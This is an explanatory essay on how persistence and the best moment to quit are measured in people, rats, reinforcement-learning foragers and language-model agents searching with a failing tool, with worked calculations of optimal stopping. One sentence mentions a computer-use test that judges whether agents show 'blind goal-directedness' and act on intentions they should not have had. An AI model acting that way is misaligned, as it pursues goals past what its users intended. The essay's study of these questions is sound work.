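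Unsolvable anagrams raise similar problems in people. *Decomposing Self-Control* timed how long participants worked on the first anagram they failed to solve. For 72 of the 116 participants, that anagram was solvable, so their times measured persistence at a puzzle that was too hard for them rather than impossible. Gignac and Wong (2018), in *A Psychometric Examination of the Anagram Persistence Task*, found that response times on 14 anagrams reflected verbal processing speed as well as persistence. The anagram test in *Evidence for a Behaviourally Measurable Perseverance Trait in Humans* does include an opportunity cost. Participants have five minutes, earn one point per solved anagram and can skip any of them, so working on an impossible anagram leaves less time for the easy ones.

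Both of Everitt and colleagues' persistence measures ranked the models much as the main score did, except for the Gemini models on the Falling Tower and Gemini 1.5 Flash on measurements. The researchers had ordered the models by their scores on Cognitive Effort, which involves no measuring, so the agreement is some evidence of a shared trait such as thoroughness, though not strong evidence with only eight models. It also doesn't show that the most persistent models persisted for the right length of time. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a test of agents that operate computers, treats some kinds of persistence as a fault. The test uses a language model to judge whether an agent showed "blind goal-directedness" and whether it acted on intentions it should not have had.

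### Putting a price on each measurement

The following example is not from the study. Suppose a block is 7.5 cm tall, so that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75 cm, and the agent submits the plain average of its readings. It loses points equal to the square of its error in centimetres, plus a fixed price per reading. The expected squared error after n readings is 0.75² ÷ n, or 0.5625 ÷ n, so

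expected loss = 0.5625 ÷ n + price × n.

| Readings | Expected loss if readings are free | Expected loss at 0.0225 per reading | Expected loss at 0.0625 per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.255 | **0.375** |
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.231 | 0.391 |
| 5 | 0.113 | **0.225** | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.094 | 0.229 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.281 | 0.681 |

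If there is no penalty for readings, the loss keeps falling as the agent takes more. With a penalty of 0.0225 per reading, the best number is 5, and with a penalty of 0.0625 it is 3. The agent can work this out before it starts, because the expected error depends on the number of readings, not their values.

In the example runs that Everitt and colleagues published, Gemini 2.0 Flash took five readings both when told to go for it and when told that nothing mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took five, with neutral instructions. Five readings would be the right number at the lower price and two too many at the higher one. If readings are free, all these runs stopped too soon.

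A price on each measurement would also help with a weakness that Everitt and colleagues point out. Language models can get stuck in a loop and repeat the same output, and a count of measurements cannot distinguish this from deliberate care. For this reason, they reported the median number of measurements, since the average showed much less of a trend. A model measuring deliberately should take fewer measurements when the price goes up, while a model stuck in a loop would probably carry on.

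Everitt and colleagues argue that their score measures how motivated a model is to pursue the goal it was given, even if developers have trained it to be brief. That is reasonable, but a habit of brevity works like an increase in the price of each reading. If the habit made a model act as though each reading cost 0.04 more than stated, the model would take three readings instead of five at the lower stated price, and two instead of three at the higher one. An experimenter who saw only the result at the lower price might conclude that the model was careless. With both results, she could see that the model responds to the price but stops too early each time, and she could estimate the size of the increase.

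The baseline would still need to reflect ability, since some models average their readings badly. The experimenter could give the model one reading, then two, then three, and record its typical error for each number of readings. Those errors would replace 0.5625 ÷ n in the calculation. In the original study, a model's early stopping can count as a lack of ability, and this change would also prevent that.

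*A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs* (Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change to the progressive-ratio test for rats. The first food pellet took one lever press, and each further pellet took one more press than the last. A second lever reset the requirement to one press, but the rat then had to wait 10 seconds in some sessions and 60 seconds in others. The researchers used each rat's pressing speed to calculate how many pellets it should earn before resetting.

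By this method, a rat that presses three times a second should reset after 8 pellets when the wait is 10 seconds and after 19 when the wait is 60 seconds. A rat that presses once a second should reset after 4 or 5 pellets with the shorter wait and after 11 with the longer one, even if it is just as hungry. The real rats worked longer before resetting when the wait was longer, and their behaviour correlated with the calculated optimum, but they consistently worked past it. The calculation includes the time that pressing takes but not the effort. If pressing is also tiring, the best time to reset is even earlier, so tiredness cannot explain why the rats kept going.

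## How close do people come to the best time to quit?

The rats that pressed past their calculated optimum still responded to the length of the wait. Similarly, people usually adjust their quitting time in the right direction, but often not far enough. Researchers have tested this with tasks that pay money and need almost no effort, so participants who carry on give up little besides time.

### When a long wait predicts a longer one

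A passenger whose bus runs every 12 minutes has more reason to stay the longer they wait, because the bus must come soon. A caller on hold may have less reason to stay as time passes, if the company answers most calls quickly and a few very slowly. A caller who has waited ten minutes then probably has a much longer wait ahead.

McGuire and Kable (2011) argue in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* that giving up on a reward after starting to wait for it can be a sensible response to what the person has learned while waiting, even though it looks like a failure of self-control. A reward that was probably close when the person started waiting is now probably far away. *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) also argues that reversing the decision to wait can be rational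 when someone is unsure how long a delay will last.

McGuire and Kable tested 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall. Each had ten minutes to earn money. On each trial, they could wait for 15 cents or take 1 cent at any moment and move on. Trials were 2 seconds apart. For half of the participants, the delay was equally likely to be any length up to 12 seconds. For the others, half of the delays lasted no more than 3.6 seconds, a quarter lasted more than 15.9, and the longest possible delay was 90. A participant in this second group who had already waited 3.6 seconds had an even chance of having to wait at least another 12.3.

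The researchers used the reward rate to calculate what a person would earn by giving up at each possible time. With the evenly spread delays, the best policy is always to wait, which earns $11.25 on average. With the long-tailed delays, someone who gives up after between 1.4 and 3.4 seconds earns at least that much, while someone who always waits earns about $6.

Nobody told the participants how the delays were distributed, but the two groups began to behave differently within about a minute. The researchers estimated how long each person was willing to wait, up to a maximum of 11 seconds. They needed a statistical method because when a reward arrived after 2 seconds, they knew only that the person would have waited at least that long. The median was 9.73 seconds in the group that benefited from waiting longer and 3.34 seconds in the group that did not.

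The earnings are less impressive. The median participant made $10.69 with the evenly spread delays but only $7.29 with the long-tailed ones, even though 3.34 seconds is within the best range. This is probably partly because each person's figure is an average over trials, which can hide quitting too early on some trials and too late on others. Someone who always gave up after 3.3 seconds would make more than $11. Someone who took the 1 cent at once in 70% of trials and gave up after 11 seconds in the rest would have the same average but make only about $6.60.

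In later versions of the task, people see a token that matures after a random delay, and they can sell it at any time. Lempert, McGuire and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, used tokens that were worth nothing at first and 10 cents once they matured. The best strategy was to wait as long as necessary, up to 20 seconds, in one condition and to quit after 2.22 seconds in the other. When calculating how far people were from the optimum, the researchers left out 5 of the 60 participants in the short-wait condition, who waited less than 2.22 seconds on average. Their measure could therefore record over-persistence in that condition but not early quitting.

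In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) put the same people in both kinds of environment and marked each with its own token colour. The best policy was to always wait when the token was one colour and to quit after 2.13 seconds when it was the other. At any given moment, participants were about three times as likely to quit when the token was the second colour.

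This study also shows why a test needs both conditions. Between some blocks, half of the participants had a sweet drink with calories and the others had water. With the long-tailed delays, those who had the sweet drink quit more readily and earned more, 1.78 cents per second compared with 1.64. But they also quit more readily when they should have waited, so the drink seems to have made them less patient in general. An experimenter who ran only the long-tailed condition might have concluded that the drink improved participants' judgement.

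Studies of the same people in different conditions also find stable differences between individuals. *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence* describes earlier work in which people adjusted quickly to a new environment but differed considerably in how long they initially waited and how flexibly they adjusted.

### Waiting past the limit

People do not always adjust this well. Mukherjee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Facets of Value-Based Decision Making in Major Depressive Disorder*, gave the task to 64 people with depression and 64 healthy people. The best strategy was to wait every time in the first seven-minute block and to quit after 5 seconds in the second. On a scale that ended at 16 seconds, the healthy participants were willing to wait an average of 14.74 seconds in the first block and still 12.87 in the second. The depressed participants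 averaged 13.77 and 12.83 seconds.

Both groups overshot the limit in the second block by nearly 8 seconds. The order of the blocks may partly explain this, since everyone had just spent seven minutes in an environment that rewarded patience. The researchers also counted only trials in which the person waited more than a second, which left out immediate quits and raised the average.

In *When to quit*, Tsypes, McGuire and Dombrovski (2026) tested 277 people aged 42 to 92. Of these, 68 had no history of psychiatric illness and 209 had depression, including 87 who had attempted suicide. In a five-minute session, participants could wait for a larger reward or give up and take a smaller one. The larger reward was equally likely to come after 1, 2, 3 or 20 seconds. The best policy was to take the smaller reward if the larger one hadn't come after 3 seconds. Someone who did this would earn at least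 50% more per second than someone who always waited.

The researchers averaged the time people waited beyond 3 seconds over all trials except those they quit at once. The average was 2.20 seconds for the healthy participants and 2.79 for those who had attempted suicide, with the other depressed participants in between. But the reward came within 3 seconds on three trials out of four, so the excess on those trials was zero. On trials with the 20-second delay, healthy participants therefore waited an average of about 8.8 seconds past the 3-second mark, roughly half of the 17 seconds possible.

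When people gave up after starting to wait, the median time was 4.52 seconds, which looks much closer to the optimum. This median leaves out every trial in which a person waited the full 20 seconds and received the reward. It also includes early quits, since about 40% of decisions to give up came within the first 3 seconds. The average excess counts those early quits as zero, so neither figure fully measures the gap.

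Quitting slightly too early also loses more than quitting slightly too late. Someone who always gave up after 4.52 seconds would earn about 8% less than the best policy, while someone who always gave up just before 3 seconds would earn about 30% less, because they would miss all the rewards that arrive at 3 seconds. A person who cannot judge 3 seconds exactly should therefore err on the late side. This might justify waiting an extra second or so, but not an extra 8.8 seconds.

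Some of the excess waiting may also have been needed to learn the delays. Tsypes and colleagues did not tell participants the possible delays, so participants could discover that a reward missing after 3 seconds would take 20 only by waiting for it. Each such wait used 17 extra seconds of a 300-second session. Even an ideal learner who started without knowing the delays would wait too long at first. Participants did learn to quit sooner as the session went on.

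Both the participants who had attempted suicide and the depressed participants with no suicidal history waited significantly longer than the healthy ones. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that depressed people waited less than healthy people when waiting was rewarded, and Tsypes and colleagues suggest that depression may disrupt the adjustment in both directions. The evidence for this is weak. The difference Mukherjee and colleagues found was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and their depressed and healthy participants barely differed in the block that rewarded quitting. Healthy people also waited well past the limit in both studies.

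### Giving up a button for good

A token always matures eventually, but a job or a research project may never get any better. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, designed a task for this kind of choice and recruited 3,632 people online. Each participant had 100 presses and started with one button, which paid one point, worth a cent, or nothing on each press. Each button had its own fixed, unknown chance of paying. Participants could swap their button for a new one at any time, for free and without using up a press, but they could never go back to an old one.

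The researchers told participants that each button's chance of paying was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A new button therefore has a 0.5 chance of paying on its first press, and one with two successes and one failure has a 0.6 chance of paying on its next. With one press left, a person should keep the older button. With two left, backward induction gives an average of 1.2 points for keeping it and 1.08 for swapping. But the more presses remain, the more a person can gain by finding an excellent button, and the easier it is to recover from a bad one. With 12 or more left, swapping is better.

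The table below shows part of the optimal policy. A person should quit if the number of remaining presses is at least the table entry, so an entry of 1 means always quitting.

| Successes so far | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 39 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 94 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 190 | 19 | 6 |
| 9 | 1,385 | 86 | 27 |

A person should never leave a button that has not failed and should always leave one with at least as many failures as successes. Between these cases, the policy can require leaving a button that has mostly succeeded. Someone whose first button succeeds four times and then fails should leave it, because 95 presses remain and the limit for keeping a button with that record is 94. If it succeeds five times before failing, they should keep it.

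People followed parts of this policy closely. At least 97% of the time, they stayed with a button that had not yet failed. Group averages ranged from 7.7 to 10.7 buttons tried, compared with about nine for the optimal policy in simulations. In most cases, people also earned more from their last button than from any other, so they were searching first and settling later, as the optimal policy does.

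They were much slower to abandon a losing button. When a button had two more failures than successes, people kept it about half of the time, although the optimal policy would already have dropped it. They eventually abandoned 96.6% of such buttons before the difference reached five. Sukhov and colleagues suggest optimism, reluctance to waste earlier effort and neglect of opportunity cost as possible reasons, but their experiment could not separate these. The stakes were also small, since a wasted press lost at most one cent.

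People probably over-persisted more than the results show. The researchers excluded 242 people who had repeatedly failed a quiz about the rules or had kept a button until its failures exceeded its successes by 20 or more. Some of those who kept a button that long may have been clicking without paying attention. But excluding them removes an extreme form of the behaviour that the experiment was supposed to measure, and no similar rule excluded people who quit far too readily. An experimenter could use a separate attention check instead, or report the results with and without these people.

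### The number of presses left

The optimal policy swaps less readily as the presses run out. People seemed to do the same. Among all decisions about buttons with at least one failure, the share in which people quit fell as the session went on.

A regression that accounted for each button's record found the opposite. It covered buttons with one to five successes and one to four failures, for which the right choice is often unclear. Having 50 fewer presses left raised people's odds of quitting by about 36%. In the researchers' regression on simulated optimal choices, the same change cut the odds by more than 90%. The button's record had a much stronger effect on people, with one more failure raising their odds of quitting by about 63%.

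The two findings are compatible. Late in the session, most people have found a good button and rarely leave it, so the overall rate of quitting would fall even if they ignored the number of presses left. The regression largely removes this effect by comparing buttons with similar records.

But pooling everyone's decisions may have introduced another bias. People who still have a fairly new button near the end of the session are likely to have quit readily all along. Their choices could make quitting seem to increase towards the end even if no individual became more willing to quit. The finding that people gave too little weight to the remaining presses is therefore more secure than the finding that they responded in the wrong direction.

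### When the instructions do not match the odds

The buttons were also worse than Sukhov and colleagues had told participants. To avoid buttons that never failed, the researchers capped each button's chance of giving a reward at 0.9 in one group, 0.8 in another and 0.7 in the third. They calculated the optimal policy from the instructions, as if the chance could be anything up to 1.

This is fair at the start of the session, because participants had no other information. But someone who had tried eight or nine poor buttons had reason to doubt the instructions. With a cap of 0.7, a new button pays only 35% of the time on average. Suppose a person has one press left and a button with one success and two failures. If the instructions were true, this button would have a 40% chance of paying and a new one 50%, so the person should swap. With the cap, its chance is about 37%, slightly better than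 a new button's 35%. A person who worked out the true odds and kept the button would look over-persistent by the published standard.

People showed little sign of having worked out the odds. If they had, they should have been more tolerant where the cap was lowest, but they stuck with losing buttons about equally often in all three groups. So the false instructions probably do not explain much of the over-persistence.

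They do complicate the comparison of how many buttons people tried. The simulated agent that tried about nine buttons had some with chances of up to 1. With capped buttons, it would have met more failures and so should have tried more buttons. People in the 0.9 group tried 7.7 on average, so they may have been further from the optimum than the similar totals suggest. An experimenter can avoid both problems by giving participants true odds, or by running the optimal policy on the same buttons people received and also reporting the gap between people and a learning agent.

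### Missing the best moment by one step

People often don't quit at exactly the best time, even when they know the odds. Zhang and Zhao, in *The Art of Knowing When to Stop*, analyse an experiment by Zhao, Vélez and Griffiths in which 210 people collected points from imaginary crystals. In each of a round's ten steps, participants could collect the value of their best crystal, or earn nothing on that step and try to fuse two crystals into a more valuable one. They knew the chance that a fusion would work and how much value it would add.

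The best plan is to fuse for a while and then switch to collecting. Suppose a fusion works 80% of the time, making the crystal worth 1.5 times as much, and otherwise leaves its value unchanged. An attempt then multiplies the value by 1.4 on average. With four steps left, fusing once more and collecting three times earns 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times the current value, which is better than the 4 from collecting every time. With three left, fusing once more earns 1.4 × 2 = 2.8, which is worse than 3. Over ten steps, the person should therefore fuse seven times and then collect three times.

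The experiment had four versions, and the same calculation gives the best number of fusions and the expected loss from missing it by one:

| Chance that a fusion works | Value after a success | Best number of fusions | Loss from one too few | Loss from one too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 times | 9 | 23% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 times | 7 | 5% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 3 times | 7 | 5% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 0 | not possible | 1% |

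The percentage of participants who switched at exactly the best point is a poor measure of how well they decided, because missing that point by one fusion can matter a little or a lot. When the best number of fusions was nine, only 32% switched at exactly the right point, and stopping one fusion too early lost 23% of expected points. When the best number was zero, only 18% switched at the right point, but trying a single fusion lost just 1%.

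Zhang and Zhao report that many people switched too early in the first three versions and too late in the fourth. People may be too cautious when fusion is attractive and too adventurous when it is not, but a preference for switching near the middle would produce the same pattern. In the version with an optimum of zero, the second most common choice was step 5. Limits on the choices could also contribute, because nobody can switch before the first step, and someone who should fuse nine times in ten steps has almost no room to switch too late.

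People moved closer to the optimum over successive rounds. Zhang and Zhao could mostly predict the distribution of people's choices better with simple rules than with the optimal policy plus random error. Under these rules, a person looks back at the last round and estimates what a different switching point would have earned. Someone who does this can come close to the best time to quit without calculating it.

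Another version of the game could test whether people tend to switch near the middle. If a fusion worked 30% of the time and multiplied the value by 1.5, the best number of fusions would be three. If this were combined with a version in which the best number is seven, a person who always switched after five would be two fusions too late in the first version and two too early in the second.

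## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning leave at the best time?

Reinforcement learning resembles the way people improved at the crystal game. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. Nobody tells it when to quit. An experimenter knows exactly which reward such an agent learned to pursue, which is a big advantage over testing a rat or a person.

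Researchers have tested agents trained by reinforcement learning on patch tasks, in which the reward in one place declines and travelling to the next place takes time but earns nothing. By the marginal value theorem, an agent should leave a place once its reward rate there falls to the average rate for the environment.

### Two patches in a simulated field

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) reported an early test in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*. Their agents moved around a flat simulated field, 32 metres square, with two round patches. An agent received 1/30 of a point for its first step inside a patch and about 1% less for each further step. Entering one patch restored the other to its full value. Patches darkened from white to black as their value fell, so an agent could see how much it would receive for the next step.

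Each agent sensed its surroundings through simulated laser beams and had a neural network with a memory component (an LSTM) that carried information from one step to the next. Training was model-free, meaning the agents learned which actions led to reward without learning to predict what would happen next. The researchers trained 12 agents for 120 million steps each, with patches 5 to 12 metres apart. They then ran each agent through 50 episodes at distances of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres. An episode lasted 3,600 steps.

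On average, the agents stayed in a patch for 121.7 steps and took 57.7 steps to reach the other one. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches, and the best length of stay also increases with distance.

If an agent stays for t steps and travels for T steps, its average reward is proportional to

(1 − e^(−0.01t)) ÷ (t + T).

For a trip of 57.7 steps, the average reward is highest when the agent leaves after about 91 steps. The agents stayed for 121.7 steps on average, so by this rough calculation from the averages, they left about 30 steps late. Staying that long lowers the average reward by only about 2%.

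Wispinski and colleagues report a smaller gap of 15.8 steps, with a standard error of 2.7. They used each agent's actual average reward as the threshold for leaving, not the best average it could have achieved. An agent that wastes steps or leaves erratically has a lower average, so the reward from its patch takes longer to fall to that level and the calculated leaving time is later. The method therefore understates lateness most for the agents that perform worst. Suppose an agent always stayed for 300 steps and then made the same trip. The reward from its patch would fall to its own average after about 133 steps, so this method would count it as 167 steps late, although it would be 209 steps late compared with the best policy.

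### Why discounting makes an agent stay

The training method also gave less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, so a reward 58 steps away counts for only 56% of its size. An agent that stays in a depleting patch earns a little immediately, while one that leaves must travel before it earns the larger rewards of a fresh patch. Discounting reduces those later rewards more, which gives the agent a reason to stay longer.

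The table below applies some invented discount factors to the same patches, with a trip of 58 steps.

| Discount factor | Weight on a reward 58 steps away | Best stay for an agent with this factor | Average reward lost compared with a stay of 91 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100% | 91 steps | none |
| 0.995 | 75% | 103 steps | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 56% | 118 steps | 2% |
| 0.98 | 31% | 156 steps | 8% |

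Wispinski and colleagues trained three agents at each of four settings. Those that discounted less left closer to the undiscounted optimum, and an increase of 0.01 in the setting went with a gap about 28 steps smaller. (They call the setting a "discount rate", but the result makes sense only if a higher value means less discounting.)

They then calculated a second optimum for each agent, using its own discount setting and travel time. They simulated leaving at once and staying for one more step, added up the discounted reward over the next 5,000 steps in each case, and found the length of stay at which the two totals were equal. By this standard, the agents left only 0.9 steps late on average, which was not statistically different from zero. With a standard error of 2.8 steps, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 steps early to 7 steps late.

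The average is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The agents stayed significantly too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left significantly too early when they were 12 metres apart. Like many of the people in the waiting experiments, they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

Leaving times also varied between visits at the same distance. In one agent the researchers examined closely, activity in some memory units rose faster during visits that ended early, as it does in certain brain cells of foraging monkeys. But the link was weak. In the unit they use as an example, the correlation was −0.12, so the speed of the rise accounted for just over 1% of the variation in leaving times.

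### Which baseline answers which question

The undiscounted optimum shows whether an agent collected as much as the task allowed, which is what matters to a user who does not care whether a point arrives early or late in the episode. The discounted optimum shows whether the agent learned to do what its training rewarded. If an agent leaves late by the first standard but on time by the second, it learned what it was trained to do, but its designers trained it on a slightly different problem from the one they score it on.

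The distinction matters for a persistence test because an impatient agent can look persistent. It may stay a long time in a patch with dwindling rewards only because it is unwilling to travel without reward. In McGuire and Kable's waiting task, the same impatience would make the agent leave sooner, because the larger reward goes to those who stay. An experimenter who ran only one kind of task could mistake a general preference for early rewards for a tendency to persist or to give up.

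The discounted baseline is fair only if the experimenter knows the discount factor in advance. If she picks it after seeing the results, she can make any stay between 91 and 156 steps look optimal by choosing from the range in the table. For a trained agent, she can read the factor from the training settings, but for people and animals she has to infer it from behaviour. Wispinski and colleagues point out that people also stay too long in computerized patch tasks, and that allowing for discounting or attitudes to risk removes much of the excess. But they cite a field study in which mushroom gatherers left patches at about the optimal time given by the undiscounted theorem. A discount factor estimated in the laboratory may therefore not describe how the same person forages elsewhere.

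Another option is to train the agent without discounting. In R-learning, the agent learns its average reward per step and judges each action by how it compares with that average. In *R-learning in actor-critic model offers a biologically relevant mechanism for sequential decision-making*, Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues argue that this method accounts for stay-or-leave decisions both in behaviour and in the brain. An agent trained this way aims to maximise the same quantity that the theorem uses, so one baseline would be enough for both questions.

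### Agents that learn to predict their world

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent leaves at a better time if it can predict what will happen next. Their main agent, DreamerV2, learns a world model, a compressed simulation of what it will see and what reward it will get after each action. It improves by practising inside this simulation. They compared DreamerV2 with two model-free agents, PPO and R2D2. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task, so they left it out of the results.

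The agents played a two-dimensional game and saw only the area around them. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and an agent could move one square per step. As in the earlier study, the reward fell by about 1% per step and the patch darkened. After 1.5 million steps of training, the researchers kept the policy that had earned the most in an episode and ran it 25 times at each distance, for 1,500 steps per run. They recorded the final score and how many steps the agent spent in a patch. With these settings, their formula gives optimal stays of 24, 30, 35 and 40 steps for the four distances.

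DreamerV2 left close to the best time. At three or more of the four distances, the optimum fell within the middle half of its stays, and the match was best at the shortest distance. But DreamerV2 tended to stay too long at three or more distances. PPO stayed so much longer that the optimum fell outside the middle half of its stays, and its scores were lower and more variable. Fonseca and colleagues show the stays as box plots and do not give the average difference from the optimum in steps.

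They trained DreamerV2 with a discount factor of 0.995 but did not calculate a discounted baseline. Doing so would have made little difference because the trips are so short. Discounting at that rate justifies staying only about half a step longer at the shortest distance and less than two steps longer at the longest. It would not explain any overstaying beyond that.

The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret because the formula assumes that an agent walks straight from one patch to the other, and PPO wandered. If an agent takes 30 steps to cover a gap of 3 squares, its best stay rises from 24 steps to about 69. A capability-conditioned baseline, which would use each agent's actual travel time, would separate poor navigation from poor timing. Slow travel probably does not fully explain how long PPO stayed, because its routes got longer as the patches moved apart, but its average stay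 was longest at the shortest distance.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's success entirely to its world model, but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. They did not tune the settings of any of the three algorithms, and the 25 runs show how consistently a saved policy behaves, not how reliably training produces a good one. Wispinski and colleagues' agents had no world model and still learned to leave at sensible times, after 80 times as many training steps. A world model may simply let an agent learn this task from less experience.

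### Hidden information and patches that grow back

One explanation Fonseca and colleagues offer for the long stays is that the agent sees only part of its environment, whereas the theorem assumes complete information. Kilpatrick and colleagues showed that even an ideal forager stays too long in poor patches if it is unsure how rich they are. But that result depends on patches differing in quality, and in this game the patches were alike and their colour showed their current reward. The agent could not always see the other patch, so any uncertainty that kept it in place was more likely to be about the trip there. An experimenter could check this by showing the agent the whole map and measuring whether it leaves earlier.

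Fonseca and colleagues also mention chance, which the simple formula for the optimum leaves out. The agent picks its actions partly at random, and apples in the patch reappear with a probability that depends on how many neighbouring apples remain.

Regrowth can change the best time to leave. The theorem assumes that the next patch is always fresh, but if patches recover slowly, each extra reward an agent takes now leaves less for its next visit. *Optimal Foraging by Learning the World Model* (Zeraati, Oña Jodar and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best policy for three patches that an agent visits in a fixed order. The chance of a reward falls by 10% with each reward taken and recovers while the agent is away. As in the waiting task with many rounds, the calculation deducts the best achievable reward rate for each unit of time. The best choice depends on the current state of all three patches,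 not just the one the agent is in. When patches recover slowly compared with the travel time, the best policy has no single threshold for leaving. An agent following it may leave a patch sooner if the next one has had time to recover and later if it has not.

In one of their examples, the three patches have maximum reward chances of 0.7, 1 and 0.3. A forager that follows the marginal value theorem almost skips the poorest patch, while the best policy spends more time there. An experimenter who used the theorem as her baseline would call the best policy over-persistent. In some environments the theorem gives no usable answer, because even a depleted patch yields more than the average for the environment and so never reaches the threshold for leaving. The researchers calculated these results and plan to test them in mice.

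Where the theorem holds, an agent doesn't need a world model to leave at the best time. It needs to know only its current yield and its average reward, which a model-free agent can learn. Patches that recover slowly would better test whether prediction helps.

### Later work and language models

In *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026) used simulations and formulas, but no new animal data, to study how foragers learn about their environment.

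No preprint up to October 2026 seems to give a language model a depleting patch and compare its leaving time with a calculated optimum. The nearest work uses foraging in other ways. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) compares language-model agents with randomly moving agents in a simulated landscape. The language models made long moves more often, which the paper takes as a sign of goal-directed exploration, but comparing them with random movement cannot establish whether they left a place too early or too late. In *LLM-Foraging* (2026), a language model helps control a swarm of robots that must collect as many resources as possible in a limited time. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) treats naming animals as a kind of foraging, in which a speaker exhausts one cluster, such as pets, and then switches to another.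 That task sets no payoff for each word, so it has no optimal moment to switch.

A patch task for language models would be easy to write in text. Suppose a source yields 20% fewer points each turn, and moving to a fresh one takes 2 turns in one version and 10 in the other. Over a long session, the agent should leave after 4 turns in the first version and 7 in the second. An agent that used the other version's leaving time would lose about 10% of the reward in either version, compared with 2% in the simulated field. The instructions should also state that early and late points count equally. Otherwise, a model that stays too long might be following a different but reasonable reading of the goal.

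## Do language-model agents stop when the evidence says they should?

Deciding when to give up on a failing search tool is much like deciding when to leave a depleted patch. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of when language models give up on such a tool. Most of the agents recognized that the results were useless but kept searching. This alone does not make them over-persistent, because most versions of the test did not penalize searches, and in those versions an agent lost nothing by searching for longer if it still answered in time.

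### A search tool that fails on cue

The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, they had a library with those two paragraphs and eight others. An agent could search the library, look up a keyword in the article it had found, or submit an answer. It could take up to eight actions per question, and the researchers marked the question wrong if it had not submitted an answer by the eighth.

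To make the tool fail, the researchers replaced its result with a paragraph from another question's library. They used six patterns:

- The tool always works.
- It fails throughout.
- It fails once and then works.
- It fails twice and then works.
- It fails three times and then works.
- It works twice and then fails for good.

An agent would miss the recoveries if it gave up at the first useless result, and it would waste actions on a tool that stayed broken if it never gave up. The main success figure is the average over the six patterns.

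At each step, Zhang and colleagues recorded the agent's action. They also asked a copy of the conversation to judge the last result, accepted only "useful" or "useless" as an answer, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the run. They asked another copy to estimate the agent's chance of success if it kept searching and if it answered at once. With these records, they could check whether an agent that searched too long had failed to notice that the results were useless, had noticed but expected better ones, or had expected nothing better and still not stopped.

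### Comparing decisions at the same step

Agents may answer more often after four or five failures in a row than after one or two simply because they have used more actions. If the tool fails from the start, an agent with five failures has also used five actions. A simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action, whatever it had found, scored +0.5 on a test comparing these answer rates.

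The researchers therefore compared decisions at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results and judges the latest one useless. In one run, it judged all five useless. In another, it judged the third useful and only the last two useless. An agent that stops after a long series of useless results is more likely to answer in the first run. The same-step contrast is the chance of answering in the first kind of run minus the chance in the second, averaged over decisions after three to six results. It is zero for an agent that stops at a fixed step or at the deadline, because that agent is equally likely to answer in both.

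The size of the contrast depends on the agent's threshold. A simulated agent that answered after three useless results in a row scored +1.00. One that waited for five scored +0.38, because it kept searching in both kinds of run after three or four results. One that waited for seven scored zero, because the comparison ends before its threshold.

A negative contrast could arise because an agent that has already found something useful has more reason to answer. The researchers checked this with a statistical model that separated the effect of earlier useful results from that of the current series of useless ones. In the three smallest language models, each further useless result still lowered the estimated chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points, although most of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change.

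### What the agents did

The study covered seven agents. Four were the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. Two were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The last was Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to use a search tool.

When the tool failed throughout, the agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time, though the researchers did not save most of Claude Sonnet 5's judgments. In general, the models also recognized useful results. Four of the five with published figures called a relevant paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first found it, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time. Search-R1's judgments are less informative because it also called 89% of genuine results useless.

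After five "useless" judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions and usually kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. The four open models had same-step contrasts between −0.11 and −0.02. The pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. It was weaker but still present when the failed results were on topic but unhelpful.

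Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool failed throughout. The researchers calculated its contrast of +0.12 from the actual failures instead of the agent's own judgments.

The agents would often have been right if they had stopped and answered. In separate runs, software made them answer after five useless judgments in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions with the broken tool and answered 114 of them (40%) correctly. Without this rule, it answered only one of the same questions.

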